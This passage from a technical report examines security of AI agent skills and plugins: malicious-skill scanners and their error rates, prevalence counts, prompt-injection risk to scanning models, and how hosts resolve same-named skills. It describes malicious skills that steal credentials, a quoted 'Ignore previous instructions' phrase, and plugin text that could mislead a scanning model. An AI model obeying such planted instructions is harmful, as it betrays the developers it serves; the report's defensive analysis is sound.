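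The gap between 91% and 2.5% for Cisco's scanner comes mostly from differences in settings and data. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if the scanner raised even one alert. Wang and colleagues counted only high and critical alerts, and gave the scanner only the main instruction text, without scripts. A team using the scanner could get results anywhere between these two, depending on which alerts it acts on. Cisco's own claims have become more cautious. It once advertised that the meta-analyzer removed about 65% of the noise while keeping "100% threat detection". The newer *Security scanner for Agent Skills packages* promises "best-effort coverage" and gives no such figures for the meta-analyzer.

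Surprisingly, adding a language model made Cisco's scanner worse on both measures. The model, Qwen3 8B, is small enough to run locally, and a stronger one might have helped. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports a test of the same skill scanner with different models. The best scored above 0.98 on a lenient version of the F1 score, and false-alarm rates varied considerably between models. The scanner's developers ran this test on their own benchmark of 5,520 cases, so it is stronger evidence that the choice of model matters than that the scanner would perform as well elsewhere.

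Running the skill gives a scanner more to go on. Truong-Le and colleagues had an agent exercise each skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes. The agent skipped dangerous actions and recorded them. The same group of language models then judged the skills with different evidence:

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's content | 54 | 21 |
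| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Content and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All of these | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record cut false alarms by three quarters and increased the number of attacks caught. With static findings alone, the models classified far too few skills as malicious. Five minutes per skill is a long wait for a developer, but it could be acceptable for a marketplace or a company that reviews plugins centrally. A sandbox run that shows nothing suspicious doesn't prove that a skill is safe, since some code runs only under conditions that the test never creates.

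### How common vulnerable and malicious skills are

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious or unsafe range from about 0.2% to over 40% because they count different things. A vulnerable skill has a weakness, whether or not anyone intended it. A suspicious skill is one that a scanner has flagged. A confirmed malicious skill is one that reviewers have judged deliberately harmful.

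Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 31,132 distinct skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and scanned them with a combination of static rules and language models. They found at least one flaw in 8,126 skills, or 26.1%, counting malware, careless code and patterns that could merely enable harm as flaws. In a sample of 1,218 skills that they categorised, the most common flaw was a dependency without a fixed version, which is ordinary bad practice. They put 5.2% of all the skills in a high-severity group whose patterns strongly suggest malice, but they did not confirm intent. In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, the method found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones, and 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable.

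Liu, Chen and colleagues tested skills to confirm which were malicious. They used static rules and a language model to select 4,287 candidates from 98,380 skills collected in January 2026. They then ran all the candidates in isolated containers with fake credentials and watched for theft and other unauthorised behaviour. The tests produced warning signs in 762 skills, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

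This is a lower bound. When the researchers reread 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, they found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second test. The test therefore left most of those cases unresolved, although a dormant trigger does not prove malice.

Other searches confirmed similarly small shares of malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of those flagged. They came from all seven registries in the collection, including ones that run their own security scans, so developers cannot rely on a marketplace's scan alone. The security firm Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) lists 76 confirmed cases from ClawHub and says that its reviewers did not have time to check every flagged skill.

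The most recent large count is by the security firm ESET, which examined about 900,000 skills. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that during the first half of 2026, the number ESET considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000. Lagonsin (2026), in *ESET warns of AI abuse & quishing surge in attacks*, gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026 and says that malicious skills increased fivefold between March and May.

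Some of that increase presumably reflects the growing number of skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub nearly doubled in 91 days, from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June. If other registries grew at a similar pace, that growth would explain less than half of a fivefold rise.

| Count | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable (Liu, Wang and colleagues) | 31,132 | 8,126, or 26.1% |
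| Flagged by at least one of three scanners (Xiong and Zhang) | 61,990 | 24,148, or 39.0% |
| Suspicious (ESET) | About 900,000 | Over 25,000, or roughly 3% |
| Blocked as malicious (ESET) | About 900,000 | Over 3,000, or roughly 0.3% |
| Confirmed malicious (*MalSkills*) | About 150,000 | 400, or roughly 0.3% |
| Confirmed malicious (Liu, Chen and colleagues) | 98,380 | 157, or 0.16% |

A single large campaign can change a registry's malicious share. One attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious. Hou and Yang cite an audit of 2,857 skills that found almost 12% to be malicious, with one campaign accounting for 335 of the 341 malicious findings. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, most of them familiar malware in a new package, and also found that a few campaigns dominated. A scanner can therefore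 do well on real samples by recognising a few campaigns and still be poor at finding other attacks.

### Disagreement among scanners

ClawHub shows the results of three scanners for each skill: one based on a language model, one based on static analysis, and VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many security engines. Xiong and Zhang compared them on 61,990 skills in June 2026. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 skills, and all three flagged the same skill only 446 times. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious.

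*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on another marketplace, Skills.sh. At least one of five scanners flagged 8,402 of 27,111 skills there, but all five flagged only 33. Nearly three quarters of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner.

Scanners should disagree to some extent, because some look for malware and others for manipulative instructions. To test the scanners, Xiong and Zhang had two security specialists judge whether each of 180 skills deserved human review, a broader standard than malice, without seeing the scanners' results. Of the skills that did, the language-model scanner caught 61%, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. Static analysis raised the fewest false alarms. Of the skills that no scanner had flagged, the specialists would have sent about 24% for review.

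These percentages apply to 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so they may not hold for the whole registry. They are still a good reason not to use a majority vote among scanners. If each scanner misses many problems and the scanners miss different ones, requiring two to agree would discard most of the useful alerts. It is better to show the reviewer each finding with the scanner's name and the line that triggered it.

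### Context and intent

A scanner can establish that a script reads a private key, but whether the script should do so depends on the skill's purpose. About a third of the harmless skills that SkillSieve's four questions wrongly flagged were for cryptocurrency, where handling private keys is normal. Four of the eight false alarms in Liu, Wang and colleagues' validation test were legitimate security tools. In another of Hou and Yang's tests, an email skill set off a rule because its safety documentation quoted the phrase "Ignore previous instructions" as something to block.

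Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 combinations of a skill and its GitHub repository in which both Cisco's scanner and a language model had raised serious alerts. To supply the missing context, they had a model read part of the repository's documentation and code. Only 15 combinations (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers manually checked 18 repositories from the flagged set and judged all of them benign.

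The result is strong evidence that isolated scans produce many false alarms, but it doesn't show that the other 99.48% were safe. The method relied heavily on whether the skill fitted its repository and whether the repository looked malicious, and a dishonest author controls both. Reading the repository is still a cheap way, at about one cent per skill, to explain an alert before asking a person to look at it, and a reviewer can treat an unexplained mismatch as a reason to hold the plugin.

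A scan cannot cover anything the plugin fetches later. The rarer malicious plugins are, the more likely it is that any given alert is false, and a blocking policy has to allow for that.

### Untrusted text in the scanning model

The language model in a scanner reads text written by the plugin's developer. Some of that text is instructions to a model, and the scanning model could follow them or accept a harmless-sounding explanation for a harmful step. A scanner should therefore present the plugin as material to analyse and give the model no tools or credentials, so that the worst a misled model can do is return a wrong verdict.

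To limit the damage from wrong verdicts, Liu, Wang and colleagues required the model to have a confidence of 0.8 to overrule a static rule, but only 0.6 to confirm a finding. On their validation set, this reduced the number of flaws missed because of the model by 23%. For unambiguous findings, such as a script that downloads a program and immediately runs it, a checker could go further and let only a human overrule the rule.

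The model's verdicts also vary without any attack. Liu, Wang and colleagues got identical verdicts for 94.5% of candidates across three runs, and 91.0% agreement when they reworded the prompt. An install-time check should store the model version, the prompt and the quoted evidence with each verdict, so that if a later scan of the same commit gives a different answer, the reviewer can see that the difference came from the scanner.

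## How hosts choose between capabilities with the same name

A plugin or skill can pass every scan and still never run, because something else on the machine has the same name. Which one runs depends on the host.

Suppose that a team's repository contains a skill called `release`, and a developer on the team already has a personal skill of that name from another job:

```
Project skill (in the repository)
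  description: Prepares a release for review.
    Use when the user asks for a release.
  Open a pull request with the new version number.
  Never push a tag.
```

Personal skill (in the developer's home directory)
  description: Publishes a release.
    Use when the user wants to ship a new version.
  Tag the current commit and push the tag.
```

The table shows what each host does when the developer asks the agent to make a release. The Claude Code rule comes from Anthropic, the Codex rule from OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, and the other two from a comparison of hosts by Yan and colleagues.

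| Host | Rule | What the model sees for `release` | Rule as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The personal skill wins | Only "Publishes a release…" | 24 November 2026 |
| Codex | Neither wins | Both descriptions, each with its file path | May 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | The project skill wins | Presumably only "Prepares a release…" | October 2026 |
| Copilot CLI | The project skill wins | Presumably only "Prepares a release…" | October 2026 |

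In Claude Code, the overridden project skill disappears from the list in the model's context, so the model isn't told that the team forbids pushing tags. Typing `/release` also runs the personal skill instead of the project's. The project's file is still on disk, and models sometimes open it, but the model will probably push a tag.

In Codex, the model has to choose between skills with the same name. The file paths show which skill belongs to the repository, but OpenAI gives no order of preference, so the wording of the developer's request may determine which one the model picks. For example, "make a release" is closer to the project skill's description, while "ship the new version" is closer to the personal skill's.

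In Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI, the agent should open a pull request, and the developer may wonder why the personal skill stopped working. Cursor's workspace bug, which made a skill vanish from the menu, involved two project skills, so it doesn't show how Cursor ranks a personal one.

These rules change, so descriptions of them need dates. In August 2026, Anthropic described the `name` field in a skill's header as a display name. By 24 November, the field also set the command that the developer types. An update to Claude Code could therefore have added the command `/release` for a skill in a folder called `ship` with `name: release` in its header, without any change to the skill. A checker needs to identify the host's version as well as the host.

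### The other locations in Claude Code

Claude Code loads skills from more places than a home directory and a repository. An organisation can install enterprise skills on its employees' machines, and Claude Code comes with some bundled skills of its own. Anthropic gives these rules for skills whose folders or files have the same name:

| Clash | Result |
|---|---|
| An enterprise skill and a personal or project skill | The enterprise skill runs |
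| Any of those three and a bundled skill | The bundled skill loses its main name but keeps its aliases |
| Any of those three and a built-in command, in a local terminal | The built-in command loses its main name but keeps its aliases |
| A skill and an older-style command file | The skill runs |
| A skill at the root of a project and one in a subdirectory | Both load, and the model should pick by the files it is working on |
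| An enterprise, personal or project skill and one in a directory added for the session | The added directory's skill gets a prefix |
| Any of those and a plugin's skill | Both load, with the plugin's name in front of its skill |
| Any of those and a skill synced from the developer's claude.ai account | The synced skill runs only under its full name, which starts with `anthropic-skills:` |

A project skill called `code-review` replaces the bundled `/code-review`, but the alias `/review` still runs the bundled version. A developer who types `/review` therefore doesn't get the team's review rules.

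A clash can also appear during a session, because Claude Code loads a subdirectory's skills only when the model first reads or edits a file there. An install-time check therefore has to search the whole repository for skills.

Some skill names trigger special behavior even when no other skill shares them. Since version 2.1.286, if a personal, project or enterprise skill called `verify` or `simplify` exists when a session starts, Claude Code tells the model to run it before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. This does not apply to plugin skills. A personal skill called `simplify` that rewrites English prose in plainer words would presumably also run before code commits.

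### Forced namespacing of plugins

Claude Code prefixes every component's name with the plugin's name, whether or not the plugin's author wants it. If `release-helper` had a skill called `release`, the model would see `release-helper:release` listed next to the developer's own `release`. A plugin therefore can't override a personal or project skill by using the same folder name.

Under this rule, in the self-improvement case, a fork installed as a Claude Code plugin would have appeared beside the project's skill instead of replacing it, and models in Yan and colleagues' tests rarely chose the plugin's copy. Copying a skill from a plugin into the personal skills folder removes this protection because the copy has no prefix.

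The prefix doesn't prevent every clash. If the header of a plugin's skill contains `name: release`, `/release` also runs that skill, unless another command already has that name. If a colleague later added a project skill called `release`, the same command would run the colleague's skill instead, even though the plugin hadn't changed.

Two plugins can also have the same prefix, because the prefix doesn't include the marketplace's name. Plugins called `release-helper` from two marketplaces would both produce `release-helper:release`. A checker should compare full names as well as short ones.

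Even the full name can depend on the host's version. From version 2.1.216 to 2.1.245, Claude Code doubled the prefix if the skill's header already included it, so `release-helper:release` became `release-helper:release-helper:release`. The shorter name would have stopped working in any script or instruction that used it.

### Commands, sub-agents, servers and hooks

Claude Code has different rules for name conflicts between other kinds of capability. It also has rules for a plugin that declares the same thing twice, for example in a default folder and in the manifest. A checker needs the rules on duplicate declarations to determine what the plugin contains, and the rules on name conflicts to determine whether those contents can run alongside everything else.

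| Capability | Declared twice inside one plugin | Same name in different places |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Folders named in the manifest add to the default folder | Enterprise, then personal, then project; plugin skills have a prefix |
| Command file | Paths in the manifest replace the default folder | A skill of the same name wins |
| Sub-agent | Paths in the manifest replace the default folder | Managed settings, then command line, project, personal and plugin |
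| MCP server | A later declaration replaces an earlier one of that name | Local settings, then project, personal, plugin and claude.ai |
| Hook | All declarations merge | No override; each plugin's hooks run at their events |

The order for sub-agents is almost the reverse of that for skills. Anthropic says Claude Code uses the sub-agent from the higher-priority location, and the order in the table comes from *Agents Overview*, an unofficial May 2026 copy of the documentation. An Anthropic page from October 2025 put the command line below the project, but it also ranked project sub-agents above personal ones. If the developer and the repository each had a skill and a sub-agent called `release`, Claude Code would use the developer's skill and the repository's sub-agent.

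Claude Code reads the MCP servers in a plugin's `.mcp.json` file first and then any declared in the plugin's manifest. If `.mcp.json` defines a harmless server called `pr-reader` and the manifest defines another `pr-reader` at a different address, Claude Code uses the manifest's version. A scanner that reads only `.mcp.json` would approve the harmless server, which never starts, without checking the one that Claude Code runs.

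That rule doesn't apply to servers from two different plugins. If both would start the same program or contact the same address, the one that loaded first appears to take precedence. Each tool's name includes its server's name, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search` without a clash.

A marketplace's catalogue entry can also change the result, because its hooks replace the plugin's own hooks for the same event. If `release-helper` has a hook that blocks `git push` just before the command runs, a marketplace that adds a logging hook for the same event would remove the block, perhaps unintentionally. Anthropic also lets a marketplace set a field called `strict` to false. If the entry then declares skills, commands, sub-agents or hooks for a plugin that has its own manifest, Claude Code reports conflicting manifests and refuses to load the plugin. This is the easiest outcome for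 a checker to handle, because the developer gets an error instead of Claude Code silently making a choice.

When several plugins have hooks for the same event, all of the hooks run. If two plugins each run a formatter after every file edit, one formatter could undo the other's changes. Skills can also add hooks, which become active when the model or the developer invokes the skill and stay active for the rest of the session. The hooks that run on an event can therefore depend on which skills the session has already used.

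### Personal-first or project-first

A personal-first rule lets developers adapt a shared skill without editing it for everyone. It also protects them from unfamiliar repositories. If a developer has a trusted personal skill called `commit` and clones a stranger's project, `/commit` will still run the trusted skill. This matters because a project skill can pre-approve tools for itself, and Anthropic warns that in non-interactive runs Claude Code honours those approvals even in a folder the developer has never trusted.

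The protection covers only names that the developer already uses for their own commands. A cloned repository can still replace a skill that Anthropic bundles, such as `/code-review`, or, in a local terminal, one of Anthropic's built-in commands, such as `/usage`.

Project-first lets a team review a skill, commit it and expect everyone to get the same behaviour. Under personal-first, the rule against pushing tags would apply only to people without a personal skill called `release`, and the team couldn't tell who they were. The skill format's implementation guide calls project-first the universal convention, although Claude Code puts personal skills first.

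Anthropic's own choices don't settle whether personal or project versions should take priority. Claude Code gives project sub-agents priority over personal ones, and project settings priority over a user's general settings. A company that wants personal skills to take priority, with some exceptions, can deploy its most important skills at the enterprise level, where they override personal ones. The maintainers of an open-source project can't do this because they don't control contributors' machines.

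Personal-first seems the better default for preferences, such as the layout of release notes, because a wrong choice does little harm and the developer can see it in the output. Neither order is reliable enough for prohibitions, because even when the project skill wins, the model may not invoke it or may stop following it later in the session. Anthropic recommends moving a rule that must hold every time into a hook, which runs whether or not the model is following the skill. Permission rules are another option, because Claude Code merges them across levels instead of letting one level replace another. If the team denied `git push` for tags in the project's settings, the denial would apply whichever `release` skill ran.

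Whichever rule a host uses, it should report what it has hidden. Claude Code does this for skills synced from claude.ai. Its `/skills` menu has a note for each one that has lost its short name, and if a personal skill is the cause, the note shows what to rename or delete. A similar note about the hidden project skill would have helped in the `release` example.

### How a full skill list hides descriptions

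A new plugin can also crowd out older skills without any clash of names, because hosts limit the length of the skill list. Claude Code and Codex differ in what they cut first:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for the whole list | 1% of the model's context window | About 2% of the context window, or 8,000 characters if Codex doesn't know its size |
| What goes first | Whole descriptions, starting with the least-used skills | Parts of descriptions |
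| What can go next | Nothing; every name stays | Whole skills |
| Warning | In the debug log | Shown to the user |

In Sahu's example, a host with a 2% limit omitted skills silently. Codex has the same limit, but OpenAI says it shows a warning when it leaves skills out. *The 2% Ceiling*, a blog post of 30 July 2026, also describes a warning for shortened descriptions. Claude Code keeps every name, but developers see its warning only if they start it in debug mode.

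When Yan and colleagues measured the limit in Claude Code 2.1.283, Opus 5 had room for 6,000 characters, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each had room for 8,000. A description can be up to 1,536 characters long, so five descriptions of that length nearly reach the higher limit, and four exceed the lower one.

Even a nearly empty installation can exceed the limit. When the researchers put two similar skills in a project, alongside Claude Code's bundled ones, 95.8% of the lists for Opus 5 would have lost at least one of the two descriptions. They raised the limit to 20,000 characters for all their experiments. Their results therefore show how models choose between skills when they can read both descriptions, which may not be the case with the default settings.

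The two hosts' methods cause different problems. For example, the description of `draft-notes` mentions changelogs only in its second sentence. If Codex cuts that sentence, the model may not connect a request for a changelog with this skill. OpenAI therefore advises authors to put the main use and the trigger words first.

In Claude Code, the effect may be delayed. A newly installed skill has no history of use, so its description should be among the first dropped. But as the developer uses the new plugin, its skills move ahead of older, rarely used ones. A skill for rolling back a failed deployment, which a team might use twice a year, could lose its description weeks after the installation. The model would then see only the skill's name, and would be much more likely to choose it if it were called `roll-back-deployment` than `rbd`.

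An install-time check can predict most of this by adding up the sizes of the names and descriptions of every skill the model can invoke, with and without the new plugin, and comparing both totals with the host's limit. In Claude Code, skills that only the developer can invoke don't count, because their descriptions are not on the list. The check has to calculate the totals itself because Claude Code's `/context` command reports the size of the list after the cuts. Predicting which descriptions will disappear also requires the developer's usage history, but a check without it can still list the skills at risk.

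If the total is too high, the developer can raise Claude Code's limit with `skillListingBudgetFraction`, but the skill listing then uses more context on every turn. The `skillOverrides` setting lists chosen skills by name only, which leaves more room for the rest. It doesn't work on plugin skills, so a developer who wants to keep a large plugin has to shorten the entries of personal and project skills or disable the plugin when it isn't needed.

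## Detecting name collisions before installation

Before a new plugin loads, a checker can use the host's precedence rule to determine which of two capabilities with the same name would run. The check only compares lists of names, so it needs no language model and gives the same result every time.

### The steps of the check

The checker starts with two lists of capabilities: those of the candidate, which is the plugin the developer wants to install, and those already on the machine. In Python, the core of the check could be:

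```
from collections import defaultdict

def find_collisions(candidate, installed, host):
    claims = defaultdict(list)
    for item in installed + candidate:
        for key in host.keys(item):
            claims[key].append(item)

    for key, items in claims.items():
        if len(items) > 1 and any(item in candidate for item in items):
            yield key, items, host.resolve(key, items)
```

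The functions `host.keys` and `host.resolve` hold the rules of one host in one version. A full check has five steps:

1. **List the capabilities.** The installed list has to include personal, project and bundled skills as well as plugins. If the candidate is an update, the checker first removes the old version from the list, or every skill in the plugin would collide with itself.
2. **Normalise the names.** The first pass compares names exactly as the host does. A second pass ignores capitals and treats underscores, spaces and repeated hyphens as a single hyphen, so that `Code_Reviewer` matches `code-reviewer`. Matches from the second pass are lookalikes that may confuse people, and the checker should not report them as overrides.
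3. **Build the keys.** A key consists of a kind, a scope and a name. The kind separates a skill from a sub-agent if the host does so too. The scope is the area in which a name has to be unique, such as one plugin or one tool server. Some capabilities need two keys because they have both a full name and a short command.
4. **Apply the precedence rule.** For each key with several claimants, either one wins, all of them load, or the host refuses one. If the host's documentation has no rule for the case, the checker should answer "unknown" instead of guessing.
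5. **Report the result.** The developer needs to see both sources, the capability that would run and the one that would disappear. A candidate that hides an existing skill deserves more attention than one that would itself stay hidden, because the developer may rely on the old skill and hasn't asked for it to change.

Hooks in Claude Code don't override each other, so the name-collision check doesn't apply to them. The checker should instead list the events for which the candidate plugin adds another hook.

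### Two plugins with a `code-reviewer`

Suppose that a developer has the invented plugin `style-guard` and wants to add `bug-hunter`:

```
style-guard/                     (installed)
└── skills/
    └── code-reviewer/
        └── SKILL.md             "Reviews code for style. Never edits files."

bug-hunter/                      (candidate)
├── skills/
│   └── code-reviewer/
│       └── SKILL.md             "Reviews code and fixes the bugs it finds."
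└── agents/
    └── code-reviewer.md
```

The keys depend on whether the host puts the plugin's name in front:

| Capability | Key in Claude Code | Key on a host without prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in `style-guard` | skill / `style-guard` / `code-reviewer` | skill / any plugin / `code-reviewer` |
| Skill in `bug-hunter` | skill / `bug-hunter` / `code-reviewer` | skill / any plugin / `code-reviewer` |
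| Sub-agent in `bug-hunter` | sub-agent / `bug-hunter` / `code-reviewer` | sub-agent / any plugin / `code-reviewer` |

On the host without prefixes, the two skills collide because they have the same key. The sub-agent does not collide with them because it is a different kind of capability.

In Claude Code, all three keys differ. But if both skills have `name: code-reviewer` in their headers, both also claim the command `/code-reviewer`, and the checker has to add that as a second key for each. Here are the results on four hosts:

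| Host | Result for the two skills |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Both load under their full names; the short command can run only one |
| Codex | Presumably both appear in the list, each with its file path |
| GitLab's agent platform | The first one that the host finds, by a rule that Sahu quotes |
| Zeph | The host refuses to install `bug-hunter` |

Under GitLab's rule, the checker can predict which of the colliding definitions the host will use only if it knows the order in which the host reads folders. If the host read `bug-hunter` first, a developer who had always received style comments would find that the agent had edited the code.

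For Claude Code, the message to the developer could read:

```
Two skills are called "code-reviewer".
  Installed: style-guard (github:example-org/style-guard)
  New:       bug-hunter  (github:example-dev/bug-hunter)
Both will load. /code-reviewer will run only one; winner unknown.
```

### Possible responses to a collision

| Response | Effect on the two reviewers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
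| Refuse | Only `style-guard` stays | The developer loses a plugin that may be harmless |
| Rename | The new skill becomes, say, `bug-reviewer` | References to the old name stop working |
| Namespace | Both load under full names | The model still has to choose between them |
| Ask | The developer keeps one or both | Nobody can answer during an automated run |
| Warn | The host's own rule decides | The developer may ignore the message |

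Refusing the installation is simple and leaves no doubt about which skill will run. But it favours whichever plugin was installed first. A plugin with twenty skills with names like `test`, `deploy` and `code-reviewer` would block many later plugins, whether or not its author intended that.

Renaming a skill causes problems after installation. Another skill in `bug-hunter` may contain the instruction "use code-reviewer", which would now lead the model to the wrong plugin. Editing the name in SKILL.md also changes the file's hash, so the installed copy no longer matches the lockfile, and the next update restores the old name. It is safer to leave the plugin's files unchanged and have the host apply the new name from a setting. AllAgents' *Plugins*, the documentation of a tool for sharing plugins between hosts, describes how conflicts are resolved automatically when several plugins have skill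 folders with the same name. A tool that does this should show the developer which name it changed.

Namespacing is the best default on a host that supports it, since it keeps both skills available and changes no files. If the host would hide one of the skills, the checker should prompt the developer for a decision. It can save that decision with the two plugins' commits and prompt again when either commit changes.

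### Three existing checks

Zeph, an open-source AI agent written in Rust, runs its collision check before it copies any files. The source code in Zeph's *manager.rs* (2026) and the specification in Zeph's *Plugin Management System* (2026) give these responses:

| What Zeph finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A skill with the same name as a bundled skill, a user-managed skill or one in another plugin | Refuse |
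| A skill path that leads outside the plugin, or a skill folder without SKILL.md | Refuse |
| A tool server whose start command is not on the user's allowlist | Refuse |
| A change to any setting except the three that plugins may tighten | Refuse |
| A list of allowed commands that would have no effect | Warn and install |
| A suspicious pattern in the text of a skill | Warn and install |
| A tool server with the same name as another plugin's | Install without comparing the names |
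| A plugin with the same name as an installed plugin | Overwrite the installed plugin |

The last row shows a serious gap. When Zeph checks a new plugin for collisions, it skips any installed plugin with the same name, presumably so that developers can reinstall plugins. It then deletes the old folder and copies in the new one. The code compares neither the publisher nor the source, so a stranger's plugin called `style-guard` would replace the developer's own `style-guard` without a conflict error. An installer should treat a plugin as an update only if it comes from the same source as the old one.

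Zeph also compares names character by character. That is right for the allowlist of server commands, where a looser comparison could let `/tmp/evil/npx` pass as `npx`. For skill names, however, it lets `code_reviewer` and `code-reviewer` coexist. Allowing both may be right, but a warning would help.

The source code, which seems to be older than the specification, also stops at the first collision, although under the specification it should report all of them. The full list is much more useful to a developer deciding whether a plugin is worth the trouble, since one collision is easy to fix but ten may not be.

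OpenClaw's approach relies on what plugin authors declare. The code change *feat: add plugin capability slots and diagnostics* adds three fields to the manifest: `provides`, `requires` and `conflicts`. For example, one plugin could provide `memory.backend.a` while another declares a conflict with `memory.backend.*`, which covers every memory backend. The change is in a personal copy of the project's repository, so released versions may not include it.

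If two plugins provide the same capability, the host doesn't load the second one. If a plugin's requirement is missing, the host only issues a warning. How the host handles a declared conflict depends on the loading order. If the plugin that declares the conflict comes second, the host refuses it. If that plugin comes first, the other one passes its own check and loads, and the host records an error only after both are active. A checker that borrows this design should look for conflicts in both directions before loading any plugin.

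Because plugin authors choose these labels, the labels can identify conflicts that comparing skill names would miss. For example, two memory plugins may be unable to work together even if they share no skill names. But the method fails if an author leaves the fields empty or uses a different label for the same thing.

OpenClaw also separates installing a provider from choosing it. Several search plugins can be installed at once, and a setting determines which one is active. This works well for services such as search, where the developer makes one choice for all requests, but it would work poorly for code review, because a developer may want a style review at one time and a bug hunt at another.

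plinde's *Check Skill Conflicts* describes a script that compares a developer's personal Claude Code skills with those in the plugin folder. It looks for identical names, names that differ only in capitals, and names that differ by a prefix or suffix, such as `foo` and `foo-skill`. The sample output covers 45 personal and 12 plugin skills and shows one exact match and one similar pair. The exact match is between a personal skill and a copy in plinde's own marketplace. This could easily happen to anyone who turns a personal skill into a plugin and forgets to delete the original.

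The script suggests deleting or renaming the personal skill, or uninstalling the plugin. It is part of a plugin and runs when somebody asks for it, so it normally finds a collision after installation. It also doesn't compare plugins with one another, so it would miss the two code reviewers above.

The validator in a5c-ai's *Plugin ecosystem* rejects duplicate skill names in a plugin's source, so plugin authors can catch them before publishing. It has no access to users' machines, so users still need their own check before installing the plugin.

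### How often plugins share names

The best figures come from AgentPluginZoo, the collection of 68,072 plugin bundles from 30,655 public GitHub repositories behind Sahu's September 2026 study. Sahu used code search to find likely repositories, then listed all the files in each one and picked out every folder that looked like a plugin. The full listing matters because searching for one vendor's folder mostly finds plugins for that vendor. In an early attempt that searched this way, 89% of the bundles had that vendor's folder.

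| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Manifest in the place that the Agent Plugins standard requires | 19.7% of 68,072 bundles |
| Manifest valid under the standard | 6.2% of 68,072 bundles |
| Manifest with fields that a conforming host must discard | 40.2%, or 27,291 bundles |
| At least one capability name in common with another plugin | 81% of the 31,901 bundles with named capabilities |
| At least one in common with a plugin by a different owner | 74% of the same 31,901 bundles |

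Plugins outside the 6.2% can still work, because most bundles were made for one host's own format. GitHub, for example, still supports older Copilot plugins without migration. Sahu calculates that 96.6% would load under the standard if every manifest had the missing `$schema` line. That figure seems to cover only the manifests' contents. About four fifths of the bundles also lack a manifest at the plugin's root, so their developers would have to move or copy the file as well.

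Conformance is rising, from 3.2% of bundles in repositories created before the standard's publication to 19.9% in newer ones. But a conforming plugin can still have any name its author chooses, so wider adoption won't reduce the number of shared names.

The names that collide are mostly obvious ones. `code-reviewer` appears in plugins by 300 different owners and `systematic-debugging` in plugins by 221. Only 28% of the 94,837 distinct skill names occur in more than one plugin, but these are the popular names, so 78% of individual skills have a name that another plugin uses. Copying within one organisation explains only a little of this, since the share of affected bundles falls from 81% to 74% when Sahu counts only collisions between plugins with different owners.

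The 81% figure is the share of plugins that collide with at least one other plugin in the whole collection. The chance that a new plugin collides with something on a developer's machine should be much lower, because a developer has perhaps ten plugins. Similarly, in a town of 10,000 people, practically everyone shares a birthday with somebody, but two people picked at random share one only about once in 365 times.

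If each of the 300 owners had one plugin containing `code-reviewer`, those plugins would make up roughly 0.94% of the 31,901 bundles. Two random bundles would both contain that name about once in 11,300 cases. Ten plugins form 45 pairs, so the chance that at least two of them share it would be about 1 in 250.

The real risk could be higher or lower, because other common names add to it and developers don't choose plugins at random. A developer who works on code quality may try several review plugins, while one who is happy with the first may never look for another. Measuring the actual rate would require lists of the plugins installed on developers' machines.

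Such inventories would also cover collisions that the study leaves out. The study counts only collisions between plugins, but the self-improvement case involved a fork in a home directory. Forks are almost absent from AgentPluginZoo because GitHub's code search skips them.

### Checking a plugin before downloading it

Ideally, a developer would learn about a collision while browsing a marketplace. The standard's manifest can't be used for this because it doesn't list the plugin's skills or servers. Sahu found that in 32% of bundles, developers had tried to list them there anyway.

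Agent Plugins explains that the standard uses fixed folders so that hosts don't have to support alternative locations and rules about which one takes priority. Relying on a declared list would also be risky, because plugin authors may forget to update it. Sahu compared the manifests in 3,998 bundles that had more than one, and found that the copies differed in 95.6% of the bundles and the plugin's name differed in 7.3%. A collision checker therefore has to read the same manifest as the developer's host, since the name in it may become the prefix.

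A checker can detect name conflicts before installation by downloading the plugin to a temporary folder and comparing the names. If the developer declines the plugin, the checker deletes the folder. Sahu's conclusion that hosts can't detect conflicts before installation is therefore too strong, because downloading a plugin doesn't install it.

Often the checker doesn't need to download the whole plugin. Sahu's method for building the collection retrieved every file path in a repository with a single request. A path such as `skills/code-reviewer/SKILL.md` includes the folder's name. The checker would then fetch only the small files that can contain other names, such as the SKILL.md headers and `mcp.json`.

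A marketplace could generate the list of capabilities from each plugin's files once per release, for all users. A checker could then compare names before downloading anything, and the list wouldn't depend on the author's memory. The host would still have to repeat the check on the files it received.

### The dispute over a common rule

Even a complete list of names doesn't tell a checker which capability will run. The standard has no rule for this, and the loading sequence that Agent Plugins recommends to developers of hosts has no step that compares a new plugin with those already installed. Sahu proposes four additions:

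| Addition | What it would specify | Existing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified identity | A full name made of the plugin and the capability | Claude Code's prefixes |
| Declared capabilities | A list of the plugin's contents in its manifest | The fields that authors already add |
| Precedence | A fixed winner, a question to the user or an error | Each host's own rule |
| Relations between plugins | Dependencies, incompatibilities and version limits | OpenClaw's three fields |

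Claude Code already has part of the fourth. Anthropic's *Plugin dependencies* explains how a plugin can require another plugin within a range of versions, such as `^2.0`.

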